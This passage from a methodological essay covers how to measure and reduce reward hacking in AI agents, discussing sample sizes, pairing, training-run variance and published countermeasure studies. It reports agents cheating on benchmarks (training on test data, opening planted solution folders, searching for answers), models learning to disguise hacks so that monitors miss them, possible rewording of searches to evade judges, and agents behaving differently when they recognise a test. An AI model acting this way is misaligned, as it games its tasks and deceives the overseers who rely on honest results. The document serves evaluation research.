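New tasks improve an estimate of the hack rate more than repeated attempts at the same tasks, because each repeat adds less information than the last. However often the agent attempts a task, that task counts for at most 1/r independent episodes, which is two when r = 0.5. Twenty tasks then count for at most 40 independent episodes, whereas 100 tasks attempted once each count for 100.

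New long tasks are expensive, however. Each SWE-Marathon task needed a reference solution, a hidden set of checks and several rounds of review, and an expert would take 40 to 400 hours to complete it. If a new task costs C and an episode costs c, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from about

m = √[(C/c) × (1 − r)/r]

attempts per task. With hypothetical costs of $5,000 per task and $50 per episode, and r = 0.5, that is ten attempts. If the researchers have a large stock of finished tasks, C is close to zero and they should attempt each task once.

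The least reliable input to such planning is r. Researchers in medicine often estimate it from a pilot study, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* cites simulations by Eldridge and colleagues, which found that pilots are usually too small for this. It is safer to plan with a range of values for r. With five attempts per task, 100 episodes are worth 71 independent ones if r is 0.1, and 24 if r is 0.8.

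Standard corrections for clustering tend to give standard errors that are too small when there are few clusters. Benchmarks often draw tasks from only two to ten sources, and if each category of task has a single source, no method can estimate from those data how much sources differ within a category.

In BaitBench, for example, each of the three task families has a different shortcut. Their hack rates are 82.5%, 72.5% and 16.3%, so the correlation between two runs in the same family is about 0.35. For estimating how often agents take shortcuts in general, the families count as a sample of three. The design effect is about 146, so the 1,258 runs give about as much information as nine independent episodes. They give far more information about how often agents take BaitBench's own three shortcuts.

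Underestimating uncertainty seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The true errors are then 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones, so 430 episodes give only the precision expected from about 70 to 155. The paper also suggests checking the intervals by comparing two samples from the same model. The true difference is zero, so 95% intervals that exclude zero much more than 5% of the time are too narrow.

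Training runs are clusters too. Suppose the hack rate of a trained model varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. With one run per arm, the standard error of the difference is at least 14 points, no matter how many episodes each model attempts. With five runs per arm, the minimum falls to 6.3 points. For a training countermeasure, the extra money may therefore be better spent on training runs than on episodes.

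### What pairing saves

Using the same tasks in both arms removes much of the variation between tasks from the comparison. In BaitBench, for example, Prasad and colleagues matched runs with and without their warning against shortcuts by model, task family, dataset size and the random seed that generated the data. The two judges agreed on the labels of both runs in 552 pairs.

| | Hacked with the warning | Honest with the warning |
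|---|---|---|
| Hacked without the warning | 282 | 55 |
| Honest without the warning | 27 | 188 |

The hack rate is 337/552, or 61.1%, without the warning and 309/552, or 56.0%, with it, a fall of 5.1 points. If the two arms were separate samples, the standard error would be

√[(0.611 × 0.389 + 0.560 × 0.440) / 552] = 3.0 points,

and the 95% interval would run from a rise of 0.7 points to a fall of 10.9.

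The paired calculation works with the difference within each pair. That difference is 0 in the 470 pairs where both runs had the same label, +1 in the 55 where only the run without the warning was hacked, and −1 in the other 27. The average of the squared differences is 82/552, and subtracting the square of the mean difference gives the variance. The standard error is therefore

√[(82/552 − (28/552)²) / 552] = 1.6 points,

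and the interval runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a fall of 8.3, which excludes zero. The variance is 3.3 times smaller, so an unpaired study would need 3.3 times as many episodes to be equally precise.

The gain from pairing depends on ρ, the correlation between the two labels in a pair. If the arms have similar hack rates, pairing multiplies the variance by about 1 − ρ. Here ρ is 0.70, so pairing divides the number of episodes needed by about 1/(1 − 0.70), or 3.3. On tasks where hacking is mostly random, ρ would be near zero and pairing would save almost no episodes.

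McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only the 82 pairs whose labels differ. If the warning had no effect, each of those pairs would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 55 to 27 would occur about 0.3% of the time.

To plan a paired study, researchers replace the bracketed term in the sample-size formula with the variance of the difference within a pair. At BaitBench's rates, 80% power requires about 445 pairs, compared with about 1,480 episodes per arm without pairing.

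A common mistake in calculating the number of pairs is to use the variance of only one arm, although the difference between two arms includes the variance of both. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation (ρ) of 0.30, which require 1,028 pairs for 80% power. Three of the five formulas and tools it examined return an unpaired sample size, and researchers who multiply that size by 1 − ρ make this mistake and get only about half the correct number. A study planned this way would have a power of about 51%.

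### When repeats are worth running

Pairing also makes repeated answers more useful. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers to each question, and reports that the answer noise was typically larger in paired comparisons. Averaging over several answers per question therefore adds a lot of power. In an example from a maths benchmark, averaging over 36 answers per question made effects about a quarter as large detectable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also cites an example from Miller in which more answers per question cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

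This is compatible with the design effect. If some tasks tempt the agent more than others, that variation affects both arms and mostly cancels. What remains is the chance variation between attempts, which repeats reduce, and any variation in how well the countermeasure works on different tasks, which repeats can't reduce. For K tasks with m attempts each per arm, the standard error of the difference is

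√[τ²/K + 2w/(Km)],

where w is the average variance of the labels within a task and τ is the standard deviation of the countermeasure's true effect across tasks. With w = 0.13, roughly the value for the agent that hacks 85% or 15% of the time, the errors are as follows.

| Design, per arm | Same effect on every task | Effect varies by 20 points (τ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 5 attempts each | 5.1 points | 6.8 points |
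| 20 tasks, 20 attempts each | 2.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 80 tasks, 5 attempts each | 2.5 points | 3.4 points |

Running 300 additional attempts on new tasks is clearly better than running them on old ones if the countermeasure's effect varies between tasks, and just as useful if it doesn't. The effects of reward-hacking countermeasures probably vary, since the strongest one in Gomez's study affected hard-coded answers and edits to test files differently.

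In BaitBench, clustering by dataset had little effect on the standard error of the paired comparison. Prasad and colleagues resampled whole datasets with all their runs and calculated an interval of 2.9 to 9.5 points for the headline reduction of 6.2 points, which includes runs where the judges disagreed. That interval implies a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 1.6 when the 552 pairs are treated as independent. But their method holds the three task families fixed, so the interval does not cover uncertainty about the reduction for a fourth kind of shortcut.

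### Choosing tasks that agents tend to hack

The easiest way to reduce the number of episodes needed is to raise the starting rate of hacking. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the agent hacks in 40% of episodes on 20 of them and in 2.5% on the rest, for an average of 10%. If the countermeasure halves both rates, detecting the reduction takes about 430 episodes per arm on randomly chosen tasks, but about 80 per arm on the 20 hack-prone tasks.

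Planted exploits make this even cheaper. At a starting rate of 30%, typical of Roth and colleagues' terminal tasks, detecting a drop by half takes about 120 episodes per arm. At just over a dollar an episode, both arms together cost less than $300.

However, the result applies only to tasks like those in the study. A countermeasure may work well where the loophole is obvious and the agent hacks constantly, yet do nothing about the occasional hack on an ordinary task. It may also work on standard tasks but fail on harder ones. Some models show almost no exploits on standard tasks, and Thaman suggests that their training suppresses hacking only while an honest solution remains within reach. A study limited to easy tasks would miss their hacking on harder ones.

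A compromise is to include both groups but run more episodes per task on the hack-prone group. In the example above, researchers could run half of the episodes on the 20 hack-prone tasks and half on the other 80, then weight the two results by 20% and 80%. They would need about 250 episodes per arm instead of 430 and would still estimate the effect on the whole benchmark.

Researchers can't choose the tasks that agents are given in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found each of its two severe behaviours in about 2% of sessions. Detecting a halving of either rate would take about 2,300 sessions per arm if sessions were independent. The actual number is higher because sessions from the same user resemble each other.

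### Starting in the middle of an episode

Hacks often come late in an episode, after hours of legitimate work that researchers have to run in both arms. Instead of running every episode from the start, they could save the agent's machine and transcript just before a point where the agent is likely to decide whether to hack, then restart from there many times in each arm.

Suppose an agent gets stuck in 10% of its episodes and hacks in half of those, for an overall rate of 5%. If the countermeasure halves the rate, a study of complete episodes needs about 900 per arm. A study that restarts the agent from saved stuck states has a baseline rate of 50% and needs about 55 restarts per arm, if each restart uses a different saved state. Restarts from the same state form a cluster, so the design effect applies to them.

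Restarting from the middle of an episode may save less than half of its token cost. In SWE-Marathon, the model wrote only about 0.5% of all tokens, and most of the rest was earlier context that the software resent with every call. If the context grows steadily and the software resends all of it each time, the first half of an episode accounts for only a quarter of the tokens, so starting halfway through would save about 25% of the token cost. Caching and summaries of old context would change that figure.

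A more serious problem is that the saved states come from an agent without the countermeasure. A countermeasure that keeps the agent from getting stuck would look useless, because every restart begins with the agent already stuck. An instruction that the agent normally reads at the start may also have more influence when it appears just before the decision. Restarts can compare many versions of a countermeasure with little compute, but the best version still needs a test on complete episodes.

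### Stopping early

Researchers can save episodes by checking the results partway through and stopping if the answer is already clear. But testing at the usual 5% level each time makes a false positive more likely. If a countermeasure has no effect, checking halfway and at the end raises the chance of a significant result from 5% to 8.3%. Five evenly spaced checks raise it to 14.2%.

A stricter threshold fixes this. For two checks, Pocock's method requires a difference of 2.18 standard errors at each check instead of 1.96. To keep 80% power to detect a fall from 10% to 5%, the planned sample has to increase from 430 to 480 episodes per arm, with the first check after 240 per arm. If the fall is real, the study stops at the first check about 46% of the time and uses about 370 episodes per arm on average. If the countermeasure does nothing, the average is about 470.

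A study that stops early also tends to overstate the effect. In this example, stopping at 240 episodes per arm requires a measured reduction of more than about 5.2 points, so any study that stops early would report more than the true 5-point reduction.

In long agent tasks, hacked episodes often finish much sooner than honest ones. If researchers start 240 episodes at once and calculate the hacking rate from the first 100 to finish, they will overestimate it. They have to wait until every episode in the batch has finished or timed out.

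### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model analyses all tasks together, on the assumption that their hack rates come from a common distribution. One version for comparing two arms is

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + uⱼ + (β + vⱼ)A,

where p is the chance of a hack on task j and A is 1 with the countermeasure and 0 without it. The term uⱼ lets some tasks tempt the agent more than others, and vⱼ lets the countermeasure work better on some tasks than on others. The average effect is β.

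Such a model moves extreme results toward the average. If an agent hacks in all five attempts at one task and in 20% of attempts overall, the raw estimate for that task is 100%. In a simple version with one arm, the weight on the task's own data is

mr / [1 + (m − 1)r],

which is 36% for five attempts and r = 0.1, and the estimate becomes 49%. With r = 0.5, tasks differ more, the weight rises to 83%, and the estimate is 87%.

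This is most useful for finding out where a countermeasure works, since five attempts per task give little information about any single task. It helps much less with estimating the average effect. When every task has the same number of attempts in both arms, the model estimates the average about as precisely as a simple paired comparison does, so it needs about as many episodes.

Researchers can estimate the average more precisely by adding assumptions, such as a prior distribution for β based on earlier studies. This reduces the number of episodes needed only if the earlier agents responded to the countermeasure much as the new one does. With few tasks, the data also provide little information about how much the effect varies, so the width of the interval can depend largely on the assumptions about vⱼ.

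Prasad and colleagues used a simpler Bayesian model to check whether the software around an agent affects its hacking. In 112 matched pairs, GPT-5.4 hacked 4.7 percentage points more often in a shared framework than in OpenAI's own, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points less to 13.2 points more. Under the Bayesian model, the probability that the true difference was under 15 points was 99.1%. This result rules out a very large effect but not one of 10 points, which is larger than the effect of their warning.

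## What countermeasure tests have been able to show

While preparing BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues ran a small test of a one-line countermeasure. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 up to five hours to train a small language model to do well on a set of maths problems, and left out the usual rules against training on the test questions. The agent cheated in two of three runs. In one it trained the model on the test set, and in the other it read the test set and adjusted the training data to suit. The researchers then added a line asking the agent to log each experiment with its result and a brief description. The agent did not cheat in any of three new runs.

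This is weak evidence. If two of the six runs would have involved cheating regardless of the prompt, there is a one in five chance that both would be among the three runs without the log. Including the equal chance that both would be among the three runs with the log, the two-sided exact p-value is 0.4.

BaitBench tested the idea on a larger scale and on different tasks. Its standard instructions already tell agents to log every experiment, and agents still hacked in 57% of runs. Prasad and colleagues then added 71 runs in which the agent also had to mark each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure and explain the mark in one line, and could not keep any experiment it had marked invalid. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the hack rate was 55.6% (35 of 63) without this reflection and 56.3% (40 of 71) with it.

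A log is not enough to keep agents honest. It may still have helped in the pilot, but its effect can't be measured because every BaitBench run had one. The results also don't rule out that reflection is moderately useful, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 18.

### Warnings in the prompt

BaitBench warned agents against shortcuts with a validity rule, instructing them not to count an improvement as a success if it seemed to depend on leaked data, duplicates or the like. The rule reduced hacking from 60.2% to 54.0%, a drop of 6.2 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 9.5).

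The rule's effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 hacked 24.4 points less often with the rule, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 points more often. Without GPT-5.4, the average reduction is only 3.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reduction of 8.9 points has a p-value of 0.011, which would be significant in a study of one model. With seven models, Holm's procedure requires the second-smallest p-value to be below 0.0083, so only GPT-5.4's reduction remains statistically significant.

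Kouremetis and colleagues found much larger effects on Cybench. In their standard prompt, they told agents to exploit the real vulnerability and not to search for the flag or a solution. In their severe prompt, they added that the evaluation was monitored, listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Agents cheated in 33.0% of episodes under the baseline prompt, 18.6% under the standard one and 8.5% under the severe one.

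With 23 attempts per model and prompt, one challenge changes a model's cheating rate by 4.3 percentage points. To estimate the effect of chance, Kouremetis and colleagues looked at challenges where a model did not cheat under either of two prompts. The model's result switched between pass and fail 18.9% of the time, or about 4.3 times in 23 challenges. If each switch is equally likely to go either way, the total can change by about 1.96 × √4.3, or four challenges, by chance alone. They therefore advise against interpreting a difference of four or fewer challenges. However, the estimate is based on passes and failures, and cheating may vary more or less.

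The overall reduction is not due to chance. Between the baseline and severe prompts, 19 of the 22 models cheated on fewer challenges, three stayed the same and none cheated on more. The average fall is 24.5 points, with an interval of 17 to 32 when each model counts as one observation and 16 to 33 when each challenge does. Results for single models are less certain. Claude Opus 4.8 went from cheating on 15 challenges to none, but GPT-5.5's smaller fall, from five to one, could be chance.

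In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth and colleagues varied how much the warning revealed about the planted files.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid a possible vulnerability" | "Avoid a possible leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
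| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The column headings paraphrase the warnings. For the first four models combined, even the vaguest warning cut the hacking rate from 33% to 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears to have hacked more after the same warning, with 52 hacks in 87 episodes compared with 41 in 86. If the two sets of episodes are treated as separate samples, the rise of 12.1 points has a standard error of 7.5 points and a 95% interval from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 26.8. The rise could therefore be due to chance, but the interval rules out a large benefit from the warning.

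A paired analysis might give a firmer answer, because Gemini attempted the same tasks under both prompts. If the label for Gemini's attempt differed between the two prompts on about 25 tasks or fewer, the rise would be statistically significant. Roth and colleagues have released the transcripts, so anyone could check this.

The most specific warnings produced the lowest rates but are the least informative about hacking in general, because a prompt that puts the planted folder off limits forbids exactly what the file watchers record. Roth and colleagues regard the vaguest warning as the most realistic, since developers rarely know in advance which loophole an agent will find. Precise wording can also create loopholes. In one task, GLM-5.2 ran the solution script and then reasoned that the prompt banned reading the folder's contents but not running them.

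In an earlier test, METR found that asking o3 not to cheat had almost no effect, and most runs still began with a plan to hack. But METR ran each prompt only 20 times, and a test that small would miss a drop in the hacking rate from 70% to 50% about three times in four.

### Why a training run counts once

With a training countermeasure, chance also affects the model itself. Reinforcement learning samples attempts at random and reinforces those that score well. If the model happens to find an exploit early, training makes the exploit more common, but another run with the same settings may find it much later or never. All episodes from a trained model come after the same training run, so extra episodes can't show what a second run would produce.

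A 2025 benchmark of countermeasures on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, found large differences between runs. Its tasks were short. The model wrote one answer of at most 1,536 tokens to each programming problem, without tools, and could cheat by defining its own version of the function that checked the answer. Each countermeasure had three training runs, and each trained model answered 113 test problems ten times each. Most runs that used a monitor ended with either almost no hacking or a hacking rate of 40% to 60%.

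Suppose each arm has R training runs and n test episodes per run. Let σ be the standard deviation of the hack rate between runs and w the average variance of the labels within a run. Ignoring the clustering of episodes by problem, the standard error of the difference between arms is

√[2σ²/R + 2w/(Rn)].

If half of the runs end at 0% and half at 50%, σ is 25 points and w is 0.125. With three runs per arm and 1,130 episodes per run, the standard error is 20.4 points. The limited number of episodes alone would give a standard error of 0.9 points. Ten times as many episodes would leave the standard error at 20.4 points, while ten training runs per arm would lower it to 11.2.

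The 2025 benchmark's significance tests did not account for variation between training runs. They averaged the three runs and compared the averages problem by problem, which accounts for differences between problems. A significant result therefore applied only to those particular trained models. If each run counts as either hacking or not, three runs per arm can't produce a significant result. Even if every run hacks in one arm and none in the other, the exact p-value is 0.1. With four runs per arm, it would be 0.03.

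In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran every experiment ten times with the same small model and loophole. Each run trained on about 102,000 responses but counted as a single result. They classed a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers or the model had largely stopped giving correct answers.

Among its countermeasures, the 2025 benchmark tested a penalty based on a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. None of the three runs with this penalty started hacking, but three runs are too few to rule out a true failure rate as high as 63%. In the basic version of Wong and colleagues' larger experiment, most runs with a probe penalty did learn to hack.

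The two results differ in more than the number of runs. The 2025 probe had learned from examples of this loophole, while the basic probe in the later study had learned from other kinds of data, and the later training lasted twice as long. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of the loophole, it also suppressed hacking.

Ten runs per condition can still be too few to establish a difference in how often models learn to hack. On easier programming problems, six of ten unmonitored runs learned to hack, compared with all ten on hard problems, and the exact p-value for that comparison is 0.09. The timing is much stronger evidence of a difference, because hacking began an average of 70 training steps later on the easier problems (p < 0.001).

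Inoculation prompting has also given uneven results. *Countdown-Code* reports that it almost eliminated hacking at test time in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In the 2025 benchmark, Qwen3-4B hacked rarely in some inoculated runs and nearly all the time in others, a spread that a single run could not have shown. The prompts and tasks differed, so both results may be right for their own settings.

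### Training tests on agents

Those experiments used single answers, which take little compute to generate. Repeating a training run takes far more compute when each attempt involves dozens or hundreds of steps.

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the clearest test on software agents. The team trained Qwen-Turbo to fix bugs in real projects, with and without a monitor that read the whole transcript. The monitor looked for patterns such as searching online for the original fix, and the agent lost reward when its transcript matched one. After each stage of training, another agent reviewed recent transcripts for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. The team then tested both models on three versions of SWE-bench.

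| Share of episodes, averaged over the three benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed, but flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without a flag | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The weak point appears to be the number of training runs rather than the number of episodes. One benchmark's flagged-pass rate of 0.13% is only possible with at least 740 episodes, but the training curves appear to compare one run with the monitor and one without it. The data therefore give no estimate of how much such runs vary. An effect this large is unlikely to be pure luck, but a second pair of runs could give quite different figures.

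The bigger problem is that the same monitor was used to penalise the agent and to measure the hack rate. If the agent learned to disguise its shortcuts, the monitor would flag fewer of them, and the disguised hacks would count as clean passes. However, total passes fell by 7.7 points, as the last row of the table shows. An agent that only hid its hacks would have kept the passes they earned, so the fall suggests that at least some of the shortcuts stopped.

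A training method can also reduce hacking on one test but not on another, so results from a single test can mislead. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained two models on agent tasks that rewarded hacking, and mixed in either ordinary chat training or training on a constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. On the School of Reward Hacks tests, the models hacked 26% and 24% of the time with constitution training, compared with 37% for both with chat training. On ImpossibleBench, they hacked at least as much with constitution training as with chat training.

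Laboratories' reports on their own models are harder to use, because a new model differs from its predecessor in much more than one countermeasure. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's hack rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt against hacking. Claude Opus 4.6's rates were 45.0% and 37.5%. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 episodes each. If so, without the prompt Mythos Preview hacked in 15 episodes and Opus 4.6 in 18, a difference that chance easily explains. On impossible tasks that used a graphical interface, the prompt cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, while Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

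*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two countermeasures used together. The model's developers added training examples based on hacks they had seen in early experiments, and had a "hack agent" probe the coding environments for leaks. They repaired the environments and reran the hack agent until it could find no successful exploit in any of them. That result depends on both the environments and the hack agent's skill at finding exploits. To learn whether the training examples made the model less inclined to cheat, the developers would need to compare it with a model trained without them, in environments that still have loopholes.

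Hardened environments are easier to evaluate because the same model can attempt the tasks before and after the hardening. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, compared a standard testing setup with a stricter one that gave agents less access to known fixes. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate dropped from 91.2% to 82.0%. The 9-point gap doesn't measure how often the model hacked, because an agent that can't look up a fix will sometimes write one itself, and the stricter setup could also have removed something that agents needed to solve the tasks legitimately.

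### Hacks that move elsewhere

A countermeasure may stop one type of hack but leave the agent to find another. On Cybench, the severe prompt greatly reduced cheating by web search but not probing of the evaluation's own files. Seven models probed those files under the severe prompt but never under the baseline prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that prompts may redirect some cheating.

The evidence for this is weak. The rise in probing from 15 episodes to 20 could easily be due to chance, and when a behaviour is rare, some models will seem to start doing it and others to stop. Under the standard prompt the count reached 29, but Google's two models account for ten of the 14 extra episodes. An agent that doesn't look up the answer also tends to work for longer, which gives it more opportunities to probe the files.

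Researchers can detect shifts from one type of hack to another by counting each type separately with and without the countermeasure, including types the countermeasure never mentions. In the Qwen Team's study, the example patterns all involve finding the published fix. An earlier review of a different version of the model found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of episodes, and a drop in looked-up answers doesn't show whether overfitting also declined.

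Planted loopholes make it easier to check whether an agent has become more honest or just avoids what it has learned is forbidden. The test needs several loopholes, with the prompt or penalty covering only some of them, so that researchers can measure the hack rate on the others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* can't be used for this because it records access to a single folder.

### Agents that do less

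Under the standard Cybench prompt, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 episodes within six messages, and in 13 it used no tools. Kouremetis and colleagues excluded those episodes. Because an agent that gives up can't cheat, including them would probably have lowered the model's cheating rate from 52% to almost nothing.

In BaitBench, the same problem made a countermeasure look harmful. Across all 71 matched pairs, including runs with no experiments, reflection seemed to raise hacking from 49.3% to 56.3%. Most of the increase came from Kimi K2.5, which went from 5 hacks in 17 runs to 12. About half of Kimi's runs in the original condition recorded no experiments, while all 17 runs with reflection recorded some. The reflection instruction may have led Kimi to do the task in more runs, giving it more opportunities to hack.

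Penalties during training can damage the model more directly. Wong and colleagues' heaviest penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for a correct answer. In 40% of the runs with this penalty, the model learned to give only wrong answers. These runs would have looked like successes if judged only by the number of hacks, so Wong and colleagues grouped them with the runs that hacked.

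Tests usually compare honest success rates, which can mislead when the tasks contain loopholes. On Cybench, the share of challenges that agents solved without cheating rose from 26.1% under the baseline prompt to 34.4% under the severe prompt, while total passes, honest or not, fell. Part of the rise comes from how passes are labeled, because a pass that counted as cheating only because the agent ran a search it didn't need becomes an honest success once the agent stops searching.

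Performance on tasks with the loophole removed is a cleaner measure. Wong and colleagues tested their trained models this way, and *It's Just a Small Weapon* did much the same by correcting the contradictory tests in ImpossibleBench. Researchers should also report how many actions agents took and how many episodes ended almost at once. Excluding inactive episodes is risky because a countermeasure may make an agent quit on exactly the tasks where it would otherwise have cheated. Reporting the hack rate both with and without these episodes is better.

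Even in the original logging pilot, keeping a log may have reduced the agent's effort or ability. The average score fell from 79.1% without the log to 70.7% with it. Less cheating can't fully explain the drop, because among the three runs without the log, the one in which the agent did not cheat scored within a few points of the other two.

### Hacks that are harder to see

Training against a monitor can teach a model to fool it. Wong and colleagues could measure this because they knew which answers passed the original tests. When a language model judged the answers and its verdict reduced the reward, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labeled test results rose from 5% to 21%. Both features made the judge more likely to miss a hack.

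Using a different judge for the final measurement does not solve the problem. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43%. Three other judges that played no part in training lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same answers, because the model had found weaknesses that the judges shared.

A monitor's accuracy before training was also a poor guide to how well it would work during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These matched or outperformed real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random mistakes contain no pattern for the model to exploit. A judge that performs well on a fixed set of transcripts may therefore still fail on a model that has trained against it.

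The best check is a measure that doesn't depend on what the agent writes, such as hidden tests or a log of file access. Where none exists, people need to read random samples of unflagged episodes from both arms. In the Qwen Team's study, reading about 300 of the monitored agent's clean passes could have shown whether hidden cheating was common.

Prompts can have a similar effect without any training. The severe Cybench prompt warned agents about searching for solutions, and the judge recognised such searches largely by their wording. An agent could find the same page with a less suspicious query by describing the puzzle in general terms instead of naming the challenge. Flagged searches would therefore fall whether agents searched for solutions less often or only reworded their queries, though nothing in the published results suggests that such rewording happened often.

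### Agents that recognise the test

An agent may also behave better because it has worked out that it is being monitored. The severe Cybench prompt told agents that the evaluation was monitored, listed the forbidden actions and threatened failure, so the experiment can't show which part reduced cheating. If the mention of monitoring caused most of the reduction, the same rules might have much less effect on an agent that believes nobody is watching.

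Researchers could separate the effect of the list of rules from that of the statement about monitoring by having each model attempt the same challenges under four prompts: one with the rules, one with the statement, one with both, and one with neither. Kouremetis and colleagues' data suggest that several attempts per challenge would be needed to learn much about any one model.

An agent may also suspect that a planted loophole, such as a folder full of answers, is a trap, and a warning about possible vulnerabilities could make that suspicion more likely. In one *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* episode with the vaguest warning, GPT-5.6 Sol said at the start that it would avoid leaked labels and quirks of the environment. This could reflect a real preference for honest work or a guess about what the researchers wanted to see.

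Counting how often agents in each arm mention being tested is a partial check on whether they hack less because they recognise the test. If mentions rise as hacks fall, recognition becomes a more likely explanation. Few mentions would not rule it out, since an agent can recognise a test without writing that it has.

Even when a task is presented as real, a test may not show how the agent behaves in ordinary use. METR told o3 that its work would help scientists and have real consequences, but o3 still planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledges that the scenario was probably contrived enough for the model to notice. A stronger test would randomly assign the countermeasure among people using the agent for ordinary work, but at the hacking rates Transluce found in such sessions, this would require thousands of sessions per arm.
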